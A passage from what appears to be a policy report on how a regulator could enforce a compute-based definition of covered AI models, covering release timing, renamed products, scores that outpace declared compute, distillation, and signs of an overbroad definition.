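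Erben and colleagues warn that developers may time releases around predictable reviews of a threshold. If many models are released in the month before a lower threshold takes effect, that would be a reason to apply it to models already on sale.

Renamed products are harder to count. The agency can look for a general assistant that disappears from a company's price list just as a "coding tool" or "research tool" appears for the same customers. It should then run last year's tests on the new product. If the scores have hardly changed, the company has probably changed little besides the name. The agency should also check new companies that share an address, staff or chips with an existing developer.

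A model may also perform unusually well for its declared compute. To measure this, the agency could plot scores against compute for models whose compute is known, fit a line, and see how far above it a new model scores. If scores typically rise by 10 points when compute rises tenfold, a model declared at 5 × 10^24 operations that scores like a typical model trained with 5 × 10^25 is 10 points above the line.

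Small differences between scores mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. The agency would also have to update the threshold often, because Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two.

A large gap can have several causes, which need different responses. If the developer found a better training method, the agency should consider lowering the threshold. If the developer distilled a covered system, the presumption in paragraph 4 already applies. If the declaration was false, the problem is enforcement, and the definition may be fine. To identify the cause, the agency can compare estimates based on the hardware, the model's design and the electricity used. Erben and colleagues would treat a more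 than tenfold difference between the hardware and design estimates as evidence of non-compliance.

The agency should watch equally closely for signs that the definition is too broad. If 95 of every 100 developers rebut the presumption, the compute figure is probably too low. If universities stop publishing fine-tuned models, they may not understand that paragraph 7 protects them. The agency should also worry if every designation ends in a settlement. *Red Teaming AI Legislation* notes that companies often settle even when they believe the law is on their side, so the agency could keep extending its powers without a court ever reviewing whether it was right.
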